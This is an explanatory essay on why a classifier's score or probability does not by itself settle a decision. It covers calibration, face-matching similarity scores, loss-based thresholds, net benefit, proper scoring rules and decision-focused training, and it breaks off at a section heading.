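# Classifier Probabilities and Decisions: Why a Confidence Score Does Not by Itself Justify a Choice

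## What a classifier's score is and what a decision needs

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, payments into honest and fraudulent, or pairs of photographs into those showing the same face and those showing different faces. Most classifiers compute a number for the input, called the score, and assign a label by comparing the score with a cut-off, called the threshold. Sometimes the score is a class probability, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the input belongs to the class, but often it is not. Hospitals, police forces, courts and lenders use both kinds of score when they decide whom to treat, search, detain or lend to. Statisticians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about how the decision should depend on the score.

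### A patient at 0.30

Suppose a model accurately estimates that a patient has a 0.30 probability of having a disease. Her doctor can't decide whether to treat her from that probability alone. The doctor also needs to know which actions are available and how bad each possible outcome would be.

It helps to picture 100 patients who all have a score of 0.30. Thirty of them are ill and seventy are not. If the doctor treats all hundred, seventy people go through a treatment they did not need. Each of them is a false positive: the doctor acted on someone who is not in the class. If the doctor treats nobody, thirty ill people go without, and each of them is a false negative. To weigh thirty errors of one sort against seventy of the other, somebody has to put a number on how bad each error is. That number is the loss. (Economists usually speak of utility, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.)

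Suppose 100 patients each have a 0.30 probability of disease. An unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1, a missed case as a loss of 5, and a correct choice as no loss. The expected total loss is 70 if the doctor treats everyone and 150 if the doctor treats no one, so the doctor should treat them. The expected losses per patient are 0.70 and 1.50. An action's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If both errors instead count as a loss of 1, treating everyone still gives a total of 70 but treating no one gives only 30, so the doctor should not treat them, even though the probability of disease is still 0.30.

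The five-to-one ratio comes from *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026), where it leads to intervention once the risk exceeds about 17%. For patients in intensive care, the same paper counts a missed death as ten times worse than an unnecessary escalation of care, which lowers the cut-off to about 9%. These ratios are illustrative rather than measured, and show how the recommendation changes with the trade-off.

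Cut-offs in actual guidelines can be far lower. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) describe American guidance for healthy women at risk of breast cancer, which recommends annual surveillance if the predicted five-year probability is below 1.7% and preventive treatment if it is higher. Such a low cut-off could be reasonable if a missed cancer is far worse than the side effects of prevention, but they found no explanation of the figure in the guideline's documentation. There is also no consensus on the figure. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the clinically plausible range as 1.66% to 3%, so a woman with a 2% risk would get preventive treatment under some cut-offs in that range but not others.

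The losses also depend on the action and the patient. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that the relative importance of the two errors may change with the intervention and the patient's preferences. A week of tablets and a major operation call for different losses even when the disease is the same. The list of available actions matters as much as the losses do. Suppose the doctor can order a test that is always right and whose inconvenience counts as a loss of 0.2 per patient. Testing all hundred patients and treating only the thirty who are ill gives a total loss of 20, which is lower than that of both other options under either set of losses above. If no treatment exists, the doctor may only be able to tell the patient the 0.30.

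### How a program arrives at a score

Classifiers compute their scores in different ways. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input to match it with a small group of past cases, and the score is the share of that group that belonged to the class. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes, and its score is the input's distance from that boundary, which can be any positive or negative number.

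A neural network ends in one raw number per class. To get something that looks like a set of probabilities, engineers usually pass these raw numbers through a function known as softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each one and divides each result by the total:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m)]

Here z_i is the raw number for class i and m is the number of classes. If the raw numbers are 1.00 for "disease" and 1.85 for "healthy", softmax turns them into 0.30 and 0.70. Softmax guarantees that the results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one, whatever the raw numbers are. Doubling the raw numbers to 2.00 and 3.70 changes the output to 0.15 and 0.85. "Healthy" still has the higher score, but the patient's supposed risk of disease has halved.

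Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would make 0.30 the better number. Of 100 patients with a score of 0.30, about 30 should turn out to be ill. If only 15 do, the scores are too high. Softmax makes the scores sum to one, and *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) treats calibration as a further requirement. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) reports that many classifiers, including modern neural networks, are not calibrated when training ends.

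One common method for correcting scores, isotonic calibration, sorts past cases by score and replaces each score with a frequency estimated from the outcomes, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower frequency. Even after this correction, the number is an estimated frequency for the group of patients who share a score. It may differ from the probability for a particular patient given all the input data about that patient. A later section discusses this problem.

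Machine-learning researchers have warned for a decade against reading too much into softmax outputs. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects several of these warnings, starting with Gal and Ghahramani's remark in 2016 that people "often erroneously" take the output for the model's confidence. Another concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network with the two classes "disease" and "healthy" will turn a photograph of a dog into two numbers that sum to one, and those numbers may not reveal that the photograph fits neither class.

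### Similarity scores: the case of face matching

The difference between a score and a probability is easier to see in face-matching software, whose scores are not meant as probabilities. The program reduces each photograph to a list of numbers and computes how similar two lists are. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tests such systems for the government, defines the score as a numerical value of the similarity between two facial images.

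Each manufacturer chooses the scale for its scores. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of software from Cognitec, which British police use to search the Police National Database. The software's thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and 0.8 was one of the settings tested. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs to test software from a rival, Idemia. Pairs of photographs of the same person scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while the highest-scoring wrong candidates scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold in the gap, such as 3,500, separated the two groups without error, though the photographs were mostly of good quality and poorer ones could shift both ranges. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*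 (2025) reports that police use a third supplier, NEC, for live recognition in public places. According to Computer Weekly, earlier tests found NEC's results equitable across gender and ethnicity at a setting of 0.6.

Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 are easier to mistake for probabilities than a threshold of 3,500, but they aren't probabilities either. The laboratory cautions that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so the lower number does not make NEC's 0.6 a laxer standard than Cognitec's 0.8. Nor does a Cognitec score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance that the faces match. With the threshold at 0.7, 32.6% of searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody anyway. The figure was 2.7% at 0.8 and zero at 0.9. The volunteers in the tests included a pair of identical twins, and comparisons of one twin with the other scored as high as comparisons of a person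 with himself or herself usually do. That is a reasonable result if the score measures likeness, but it would be a bad one if the score were the probability that two images show the same person.

Turning likeness into a probability also requires the base rate, which is the share of the relevant population that is in the class. If 150 of the 1,000 patients at a clinic have a disease, the base rate is 15%. For a police search, the relevant base rate is the share of searches in which the person is in the database. At the 0.8 setting, the Cognitec software found the right person in 99.0% of those searches. If police run 1,000 searches and the person is in the database in 900 of them, the software returns about 891 right candidates and 3 wrong ones, counting one per search, so a returned candidate is almost certainly right. If the person is in the database in only 10 of the 1,000, the same software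 at the same threshold returns about 10 right candidates and 27 wrong ones, so a returned candidate is right about a quarter of the time.

Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, set out the general conversion, which is an application of Bayes' rule. Let g(s) be how often pairs from the same person get the score s, f(s) how often pairs from different people get it, and b the share of comparisons that really are of the same person. Then

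probability of the same person = g(s)·b / [g(s)·b + f(s)·(1 − b)]

Neto and colleagues tested five face-recognition models, and in nearly every case probabilities computed this way followed the observed frequencies more closely than earlier confidence measures did. They set b at one half for simplicity but note that an operator should replace it with a value that suits the application. In a search of one photograph against 180,000, nearly every comparison is between two different people, so one half would be badly wrong.

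### The threshold, and the label at 0.5

A threshold turns a score into an action or a label. For example, everyone who scores at or above it gets the treatment, and everyone below it does not. In the earlier example of the clinic, 150 of the 1,000 patients are ill. If the clinic's model is calibrated and 500 patients score 0.02, 300 score 0.10, 100 score 0.30 and 100 score 0.80, these groups contain 10, 30, 30 and 80 ill people, respectively.

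| Threshold | Patients treated | False positives | False negatives | Total loss if both errors count 1 | Total loss if a missed case counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 370 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 290 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 360 | 10 | 370 | 410 |

Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases unnecessary treatments, so the best row depends on the losses. The next section derives a formula for the best threshold.

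In practice the threshold is very often 0.5, and often nobody chose it. In scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, one command returns probabilities and another returns labels using a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The patient at 0.30 would be labelled "healthy". Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* divides classification into a statistical problem (what is the chance of rain?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?), and calls the fixed rule "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". Its example is tumour detection, where a missed cancer does much more harm than further tests and the cut-off may need to be much lower. The library also includes a tool that searches for a better threshold. Unless the user names another goal, the tool maximises balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of ill and of healthy patients who get the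 right label. That default also depends on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters, and the user may never have made that judgement.

Dominitz and Manski call the cut-off of one half a convention without a clear principle behind it. They can justify it when the two errors are equally bad and the prediction model is correct, but generally not otherwise. The clinic's figures are consistent with this. A cut-off of 0.50 gives the lowest total loss if both errors count the same. If the errors are weighted five to one, it gives a total loss of 370, compared with 290 at another cut-off, and leaves 70 of the 150 ill patients untreated.

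The threshold is harder to notice with language models, because the user sees only a word. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, tested models that answer yes or no to questions about medical images. Such a model computes a probability for every possible next word. The researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a score. A model that simply outputs the likelier of the two words in effect applies a threshold of 0.5 to this score, but the researchers could set the threshold at any value.

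Their most striking case was MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, which was asked whether a chest X-ray was free of findings. At the default threshold it answered "no" for every image, so it missed every normal one. Yet its scores were informative. Given a random normal image and a random abnormal one, the model scored the normal one higher about 92% of the time. With the threshold at 0.005, it correctly identified 94.5% of the normal images and still flagged 69.6% of the abnormal ones. When the question was whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, the default threshold gave too many "yes" answers, and the better threshold was 0.899.

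Wienholt and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised the sum of the two success rates, so "better" here means better by that measure. The sum is convenient for comparison but does not include how much a missed finding harms a patient. A hospital would still have to decide how much weight to give that harm, and a threshold of 0.005 would miss almost a third of the abnormal images.

### Where the disagreement lies

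Everyone in the debate can accept the arithmetic so far, but they disagree about who should do each part of it and whether it is the right arithmetic to use.

Some people think a model should supply probabilities and its users should choose the threshold, since they know the consequences of each kind of error. Others would build the decision into the model, so that its training concentrates on the errors that matter for the choice. A third group, mostly philosophers of science, argue that the probability already reflects values, because somebody had to decide which data and which risks of error were acceptable. Some writers in law and ethics hold that for certain acts, such as convicting a person, even a very high probability is not enough if it rests only on frequencies in a group. Researchers who study cause and effect object that the likely outcome is the wrong quantity, because the doctor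 needs to know how much the treatment would change the outcome for the patient at 0.30, who might recover without treatment or remain ill despite it.

Three questions recur in these disputes and depend more on evidence: whether the probability holds for the case at hand or only on average, whether people decide well when given a score, and who sets the threshold and is accountable for it when the decision goes wrong.

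## The view that models should give probabilities and users should choose

Many statisticians and decision theorists think a model's builder should estimate the probability and leave the decision to the user. The argument for this view is older than today's classifiers, and an early version concerned a polio vaccine.

### One vaccine and two decisions

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He agreed that accepting a hypothesis means weighing the harm of a mistake, and concluded that scientists should tell people how probable hypotheses are instead of accepting or rejecting them.

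Jeffrey imagined a laboratory that tests a sample from a batch of vaccine and finds no active virus. The result gives some probability to the hypothesis that the whole batch is safe. Rudner argued that whether this probability is high enough depends on the harm a bad batch would do, so a factory might pass ball bearings for roller skates at a probability too low for vaccine. Jeffrey pointed out that the hypothesis alone doesn't settle how much harm there would be. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a veterinarian might use a batch that a physician could reasonably refuse to give to children.

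If the laboratory issues a single verdict, it will fail one of them. Accepting the hypothesis exposes children to a risk the physician would not take, and rejecting it makes the veterinarian throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey considered using the strictest standard anyone might need, but that would be wrong for everyone with less to lose. The laboratory could instead issue a separate verdict for each use, or give both people the same probability and let each of them decide. Separate verdicts are workable for two uses, but much less so for a scientific law, which people rely on in many decisions with different stakes, or for a classifier that a company sells to hundreds of clinics.

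Jeffrey argued that an all-or-nothing action doesn't require an all-or-nothing belief. His example is a skater at a frozen lake, who can't arrange to fall in only part way if the ice breaks. Suppose she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and that an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Skating then has a positive expected value (4 − 1 = 3 on Jeffrey's scale, against 0 for staying on the bank), so she should skate. She can reach this decision without treating it as certain that the ice will hold.

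Jeffrey admitted that his position had serious difficulties, which might be fatal. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes the probability of a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble ordinary scientific practice, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability. Rudner had already raised another objection, which Jeffrey counted among the weightiest, that a scientist who reports a probability has thereby accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. Rudner's objection applies to classifiers as well as to laws of physics, but the lack of a theory matters less for a classifier, because a hospital can compare the classifier's probabilities with what happened to past patients.

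### Harrell's case against labels

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, made a similar argument to machine-learning researchers in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017). A program that outputs only "diseased" or "healthy" has already combined a prediction with a decision. Its designer has therefore decided for every user how much each error matters, which Harrell says "usurps the decision maker". The designer also makes this choice too early, before anyone knows the patient, her wishes or the available treatments. If the consequences of errors change, someone has to rework the classification rule, but the estimated probability is still usable.

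Harrell disagrees with doctors who say they need a yes or a no in the end. When the probability is in the middle, the best choice is often to gather more data. Many other choices are reversible. For example, a doctor can start a drug at a low dose and adjust it later. An operation is irreversible, but the surgeon and the patient can still choose when to do it. When a yes-or-no choice is necessary, Harrell wants people to make it at the point of care, when they know all the losses.

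A label also doesn't show how close a decision was. A program with a cut-off of 0.5 labels a patient "healthy" whether the probability of disease is 0.1 or 0.4. If the probability is 0.1 and a doctor leaves the patient untreated, the chance that this is a mistake is 0.1. The same doctor might order a laboratory test or a biopsy if the probability were 0.4.

Harrell also criticizes how classifiers handle base rates. In a sample with 1,000 ill people and 1,000,000 healthy ones, a classifier that labels everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time. To avoid this, some researchers discard healthy cases until the two groups are about equal, but the resulting classifier is suited to a population where half the people are ill. With logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, an analyst can keep all the data and adjust a single constant when applying the model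 to a population with a different base rate.

Developers could answer much of this criticism by giving users the score that most classifiers already compute. Harrell also exempts tasks where the right answer is nearly certain, such as reading printed letters. This exception matters for the rival view in the next section.

### From losses to a threshold

A user who has a probability needs a rule for acting on it. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, a the loss from a false positive and b the loss from a false negative, with no loss for a correct choice. Treatment is a mistake only if she is healthy, so its expected loss is (1 − p)a. Doing nothing is a mistake only if she is ill, so its expected loss is pb. Treatment has the lower expected loss when

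(1 − p)a < pb, or equivalently p > a/(a + b).

The best threshold is therefore a/(a + b), the probability at which the two actions are equally good. In the previous section's clinic of 1,000 patients, a missed case counted five times as much as an unnecessary treatment, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. The clinic should then treat only the patients who scored 0.30 and 0.80, the policy with the lowest total loss in the earlier table.

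The patient at 0.30 shows how the losses and the available actions change the choice:

| Losses and options | Treat | Do nothing | Biopsy first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 9 (threshold 0.10) | 0.7 | 2.7 | not available | Treat |
| a = 1, b = 1 (threshold 0.50) | 0.7 | 0.3 | not available | Do nothing |
| a = 1, b = 9, with a perfect biopsy that costs 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | Biopsy first |

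The biopsy replaces the single threshold with two. It is better than doing nothing when 9p is above 0.5, which means p is above about 0.056, and better than immediate treatment when p is below 0.5. Between those values the doctor should test first, as Harrell recommends for probabilities in the middle. If the two errors were equally bad, doing nothing would be better than the biopsy for this patient, because its expected loss would be only 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the biopsy.

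The formula also applies to Jeffrey's example. Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of being contaminated, and discarding a good batch counts as a loss of 1. If the physician counts injecting contaminated vaccine as a loss of 1,000, she should discard any batch whose chance of contamination is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so she discards this one. A veterinarian who counts the same mistake as a loss of 10 has a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, so the veterinarian uses the batch.

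In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard and colleagues use statins, whose harms are relatively small, as an example of a treatment that warrants a low threshold, and major cancer surgery as an example of one that warrants a higher threshold.

Even a correct choice can bring a loss, as when a man treated for prostate cancer suffers side effects. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues set the loss from an untreated cancer at 1 and the loss from treatment at c. Every treated man bears the loss c, whether or not he has cancer, so treating a man who has it saves 1 − c. That makes a equal to c and b equal to 1 − c, and the threshold is c. If the side effects are a tenth as bad as the untreated cancer, doctors should treat when the probability of cancer is above 10%.

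Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that a decision maker who wants the best average result needs only the probabilities of the possible states given the observation. For example, if a doctor knows that the probability of disease given a scan is exactly 0.30, looking at the scan itself would not improve her choice. The proof supports having models give probabilities and users choose, but it assumes that the probability correctly reflects everything the scan reveals, which even calibration does not guarantee.

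Simeone also considers decision makers who want a result they can count on with a given probability, such as 90%. They can take a set of possible states that contains the true one with at least that probability, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. For the patient with a 0.30 probability of illness, the set must include both "ill" and "healthy". With a = 1 and b = 9, the worst-case loss is 1 for treating and 9 for doing nothing, so the doctor treats. A doctor content with 60% could use the set containing only "healthy", which has a probability of 0.70, and would do nothing. Doctors with different attitudes to risk may need different sets, but each can work out their own from the model's probability.

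### The losses hidden in common measures

Researchers usually judge a classifier by a summary number, which also weights the errors. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly. It counts every error equally, so a = b. Few legal systems would treat a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release, but Flores and colleagues note that a developer who maximises accuracy in criminal sentencing does so.

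Harrell makes a further objection to accuracy in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017). Moving one patient's estimate from just below the threshold to just above it changes the number of correct classifications by one, but moving it from 0.51 to 0.99 changes nothing. This can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Harrell simulated 400 people whose chance of an outcome depended on both age and sex. The model that used only age had the highest accuracy, although standard statistical tests correctly showed that sex mattered too. A rule that predicted the outcome for everybody, without using any data about them, was 57.3% accurate, only slightly below the model that used sex alone.

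Harrell recommends proper scoring rules, which are measures that reach their best value when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. The most common is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A patient given a 0.30 probability of illness adds (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 to the total being averaged if ill, and 0.30² = 0.09 if healthy.

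The Brier score is also an average over users with different losses. Let the losses be a = c and b = 1 − c, so that each user's threshold is c, and suppose there is one user for every value of c between 0 and 1. If the patient at 0.30 is ill, users with thresholds below 0.30 treat her and lose nothing. Those with higher thresholds don't treat her, and each has a loss of 1 − c. The average loss over all users is 0.7²/2 = 0.245, half of her contribution of 0.49 to the Brier score. If she is healthy, the users with thresholds below 0.30 treat her unnecessarily, and the average loss is 0.045, again half of her contribution.

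A developer who doesn't know who will use a model might prefer the Brier score to accuracy, because the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold, while accuracy depends only on decisions made at a threshold of one half. But equal weighting is also a choice. It gives half the weight to users who think an unnecessary treatment is worse than a missed disease, which would be an odd view for many diseases. Another proper rule, log loss, gives more weight to users with very low or very high thresholds. Its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so a single probability of 0 for someone who turns out to be ill makes the total infinite.

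A fourth measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC too can be read as an average loss over users whose thresholds are distributed in the same way as the model's scores. He objected that this makes the importance of missing a cancer depend on the scores a model happens to produce, and Flores and colleagues agree.

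Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, defend the AUC by asking how the user will set the threshold. They compared two models on the same data and calculated the expected loss over an even spread of loss ratios:

| How the user sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the user's loss ratio, as in the formula above | 0.328 | 0.231 |
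| So that the share of cases labelled positive matches the loss ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranked cases better than model B, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.67, but had a worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). A user who put A's scores into the formula would do worse than with B, but one who used only the order of A's scores would do better than anyone could with B under these three rules. So a model's expected loss can't be calculated until someone specifies both the losses and how the user will set the threshold. This is a problem for the view that models should simply give users a probability, because the formula can be an inferior way to use a model whose probabilities are poor.

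The AUC is more obviously useful when resources are fixed. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds needs to know which ten patients to admit, and a firm that can afford to advertise to 500 people needs to find the 500 most likely buyers. These limits set the cut-off, so the order of the scores is what matters. Someone still has to judge whether all ten patients would benefit from a bed.

### Net benefit and decision curves

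Medical researchers have a measure that includes the losses openly. Net benefit counts the patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts the unnecessary treatments, after weighting these by how bad they are:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − [t/(1 − t)] × (false positives / n)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the user's threshold. The weight t/(1 − t) equals a/b. At a threshold of 0.10, an unnecessary treatment counts one ninth as much as a necessary one, so a doctor with that threshold would accept nine unnecessary treatments to treat one ill patient.

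A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, next to the results of treating everyone and of treating no one. A model is useful to people with a given threshold only if it does better than both. For the clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 150 are ill, the curve would pass through these points:

| Threshold | Missed case compared with unnecessary treatment | Use the model | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
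|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 times as bad | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 times as bad | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 5 times as bad | 0.092 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 0.50 | equally bad | 0.060 | −0.700 | 0 |
| 0.90 | one ninth as bad | 0 | −7.500 | 0 |

At the five-to-one ratio, using the model is as valuable as treating 92 of the ill patients and nobody unnecessarily. At a threshold of 0.01, the same probabilities are worthless. The lowest score is 0.02, so a doctor with that threshold would treat everyone with or without the model. The model is also worthless at 0.90, because no patient scores that high. Accuracy and AUC don't measure these differences in value, since neither depends on the user's losses.

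Millard and colleagues describe decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, as the main method for assessing whether a clinical model is useful. They also propose drawing a second curve that shows the highest net benefit the model could reach with corrected probabilities. A large gap between the curves at a hospital's threshold would be a reason to correct the model's probabilities before building a new model.

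Net benefit and the Brier score can give opposite rankings. In a simulation that Flores and colleagues reproduced from earlier critics of the Brier score, a test that rarely gave false positives had a better Brier score than a well-calibrated model, 0.14 against 0.17. But for a doctor with a threshold of 5%, the test had a net benefit of 0.10 and the model had 0.16. A doctor with such a low threshold is very concerned about missing ill people, and the test missed too many. Its good Brier score reflected its performance at much higher thresholds.

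The disagreement comes from averaging over thresholds. Millard and colleagues show that at any single threshold, net benefit and the corresponding point on a curve of Brier losses always favour the same model. But net benefits at different thresholds are not on a common scale. The formula fixes the value of correctly treating an ill patient at 1 and lets the harm of an unnecessary treatment vary, so summing across thresholds assumes that all patients gain equally from treatment. That assumption is wrong if some of them find the side effects much harder to bear. To get one number for a varied group of patients, an analyst has to choose how to weight them.

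### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues also checked how often researchers use measures that reflect the losses. They gathered 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). They gave the text of each paper to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, and asked whether the paper involved a two-class classifier and which measures it reported.

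Among the papers that did involve one, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported the AUC. Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML.

The main pattern also appeared with a larger model from the same company, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People checked a few papers by hand and found that the records of accuracy and AUC were reliable, but that records of measures a paper might mention without using were less so. This sample is too small to estimate an error rate, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between accuracy and the Brier score is probably too wide for such errors to explain.

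The further claim, that researchers are using the wrong measures for their applications, has weaker support. It depends on whether users of the classifiers would decide each case separately or have a fixed number of places to fill. Sonnet's answers suggested that separate decisions were overwhelmingly more common, but Flores and colleagues left these answers out of their summary because the question required more complex reasoning. Researchers may report accuracy in a conference paper so that others can compare results, and a hospital that adopts the model could still set its own threshold.

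### When users cannot state their losses

The practical objection to this view is that users don't know their losses. Few doctors could say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, and two who tried might give very different answers. If users can't put numbers on their losses, a probability alone doesn't help them decide.

Jeffrey noted that applying the rule to a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in utility. For the patient at 0.30, the one ratio needed is how many times worse it is to leave her untreated if she is ill than to treat her if she is healthy. A doctor can estimate this ratio by asking herself how many unnecessary treatments she would accept to treat one ill person.

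Any fixed threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if nobody states it. The 1.7% cut-off in the American breast cancer guidance makes sense if failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. A doctor or patient who thinks that figure is wrong has a reason to question the cut-off, which she lacked while the figure was implicit.

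A rough range for the relative losses is often enough. Suppose the doctors at the clinic can agree only that a missed case is between 3 and 20 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The threshold then lies between about 0.05 and 0.25. The 500 patients at 0.02 are below this range and the 200 at 0.30 or 0.80 are above it, so the doctors can agree on whether to treat 700 of the 1,000 patients. They still have to decide whether to treat the 300 patients at 0.10, of whom 30 are ill, because that decision depends on where in the range the threshold lies.

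A range of thresholds can also be enough to choose between models. For preventive treatment of breast cancer, Flores and colleagues took 1.66% to 3% as the plausible thresholds, which means failing to treat a future case is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. They calculated a Brier score averaged over only that range. The method raises every estimate below 1.66% to 1.66% and lowers every estimate above 3% to 3%, because differences outside the range would not change anyone's decision. It then subtracts the score that a perfect forecast would get under the same limits.

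They compared four models on data from American breast-screening records. Three had ordinary Brier scores of about 0.0263. The fourth, modified to use a threshold of 2% during training, looked much worse, with a score of 0.0415. But within the plausible range, its average loss was about 18% lower than that of the others, and it remained the best when they moved the limits of the range moderately. Choosing the best model for these patients therefore did not require an exact ratio.

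The same result gives some support to building the decision into the model. The winning model did better near 2% because its developers chose a threshold before training it. But its probabilities were worse over the full range, so a user whose threshold was far above 3% would have been better off with one of the other three models.

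## The view that the decision should be built into the model

For anyone who will use a model only near one threshold, as with the breast-screening model, worse probabilities elsewhere are an acceptable trade-off. Some researchers in machine learning and operations research (the mathematical study of planning problems such as routing and stock control) would apply this reasoning widely. They argue that when people want a model for a particular decision, its developers should train and judge it on that decision.

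### An easier problem than estimating every probability

The mathematician Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent the support vector machine, advised in the 1990s that people with limited data should solve the problem they have without first solving a harder and more general one. Estimating every patient's probability of disease is the more general problem, because the estimates could be used with any threshold. A doctor whose threshold is 1/6 only needs to know which patients' probabilities are above it.

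Suppose a clinic has records of 20 patients with similar test results, and 16 of them were ill. The true rate of illness among such patients could easily be 0.60 or 0.90, so the clinic has a poor estimate of the probability. But the rate is almost certainly above 1/6, which is enough to justify treating the next patient with similar results.

Patients close to the threshold are harder to decide about, but a wrong choice for them adds less expected loss. If a group's true rate is 0.15, the clinic would need nearly 2,000 records to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1/6. If an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 5, the expected loss for this group is 0.85 for treating and 0.75 for not treating, so the wrong choice adds 0.10 per patient. For a group at 0.80, the wrong choice adds 3.8.

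Simon (2014), in *Class probability estimation for medical studies*, agrees with Vapnik that accurate probabilities are harder to get than accurate classifications, especially when researchers measure more features, such as genes, than they have patients. In simulations he discusses, methods that would find the right probabilities with unlimited data often gave very poor estimates with realistic amounts of data, and sometimes even with a lot of data and few features. But Simon still wants medical models to give calibrated probabilities, so that patients and physicians can apply their own utilities.

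### Training on the loss of the decision

Developers usually train a model to reduce its prediction error, such as the squared difference between predicted and actual values. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training it to reduce the loss from the final decision instead. Suppose a driver has to choose between two roads and takes whichever one a model predicts to be faster:

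| | Road A (minutes) | Road B (minutes) | Total squared error | Driver takes | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual times | 30 | 32 | | | |
| Accurate model | 33 | 31 | 10 | B | 2 |
| Inaccurate model | 10 | 60 | 1,184 | A | 0 |

The inaccurate model's predictions are far off, but the driver who uses them gets the better road. The last column shows Elmachtoub and Grigas's loss, which is the actual cost of the option that looked best under the prediction minus the cost of the option that was best. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026), which extends their method, describes this as decision regret.

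Their own example also has two roads, with 20 past observations of the travel costs and one variable that helps predict them. The true relationship is curved, but the model can only fit a straight line for each road. Least squares gives lines that stay close to the data but cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the wrong road for a range of values. Training on the decision loss instead moves the crossing to the right place, and the driver takes the right road in all 20 cases, even though the lines are far from the data.

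This loss is hard to train on because most small changes to a prediction leave it the same, and it jumps when the choice of road changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute that is never lower than the true loss. In the table's example, the substitute equals the larger of 0 and 2 − 2δ, where δ is the number of minutes by which the model predicts road A to be faster. The accurate model has δ = −2, which gives a substitute loss of 6. This loss falls steadily as δ rises and reaches 0 at δ = 1, so training can adjust the model in the right direction even before the driver's choice changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, for a problem with two classes and equal losses, the substitute is the loss that support vector machines use.

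In their experiments on finding the shortest route, a simple linear model trained this way did better than random forests, a more flexible method that averages many decision trees, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. The advantage grew as the model's form became less suitable for the data. This is to be expected, because a model that correctly predicted the average loss from every option would already lead to the best choices. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Grigas, 2021) later showed how performance on the substitute loss relates to performance on the true decision loss, and tested the method on classification problems with unequal losses.

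### When the losses or the options change

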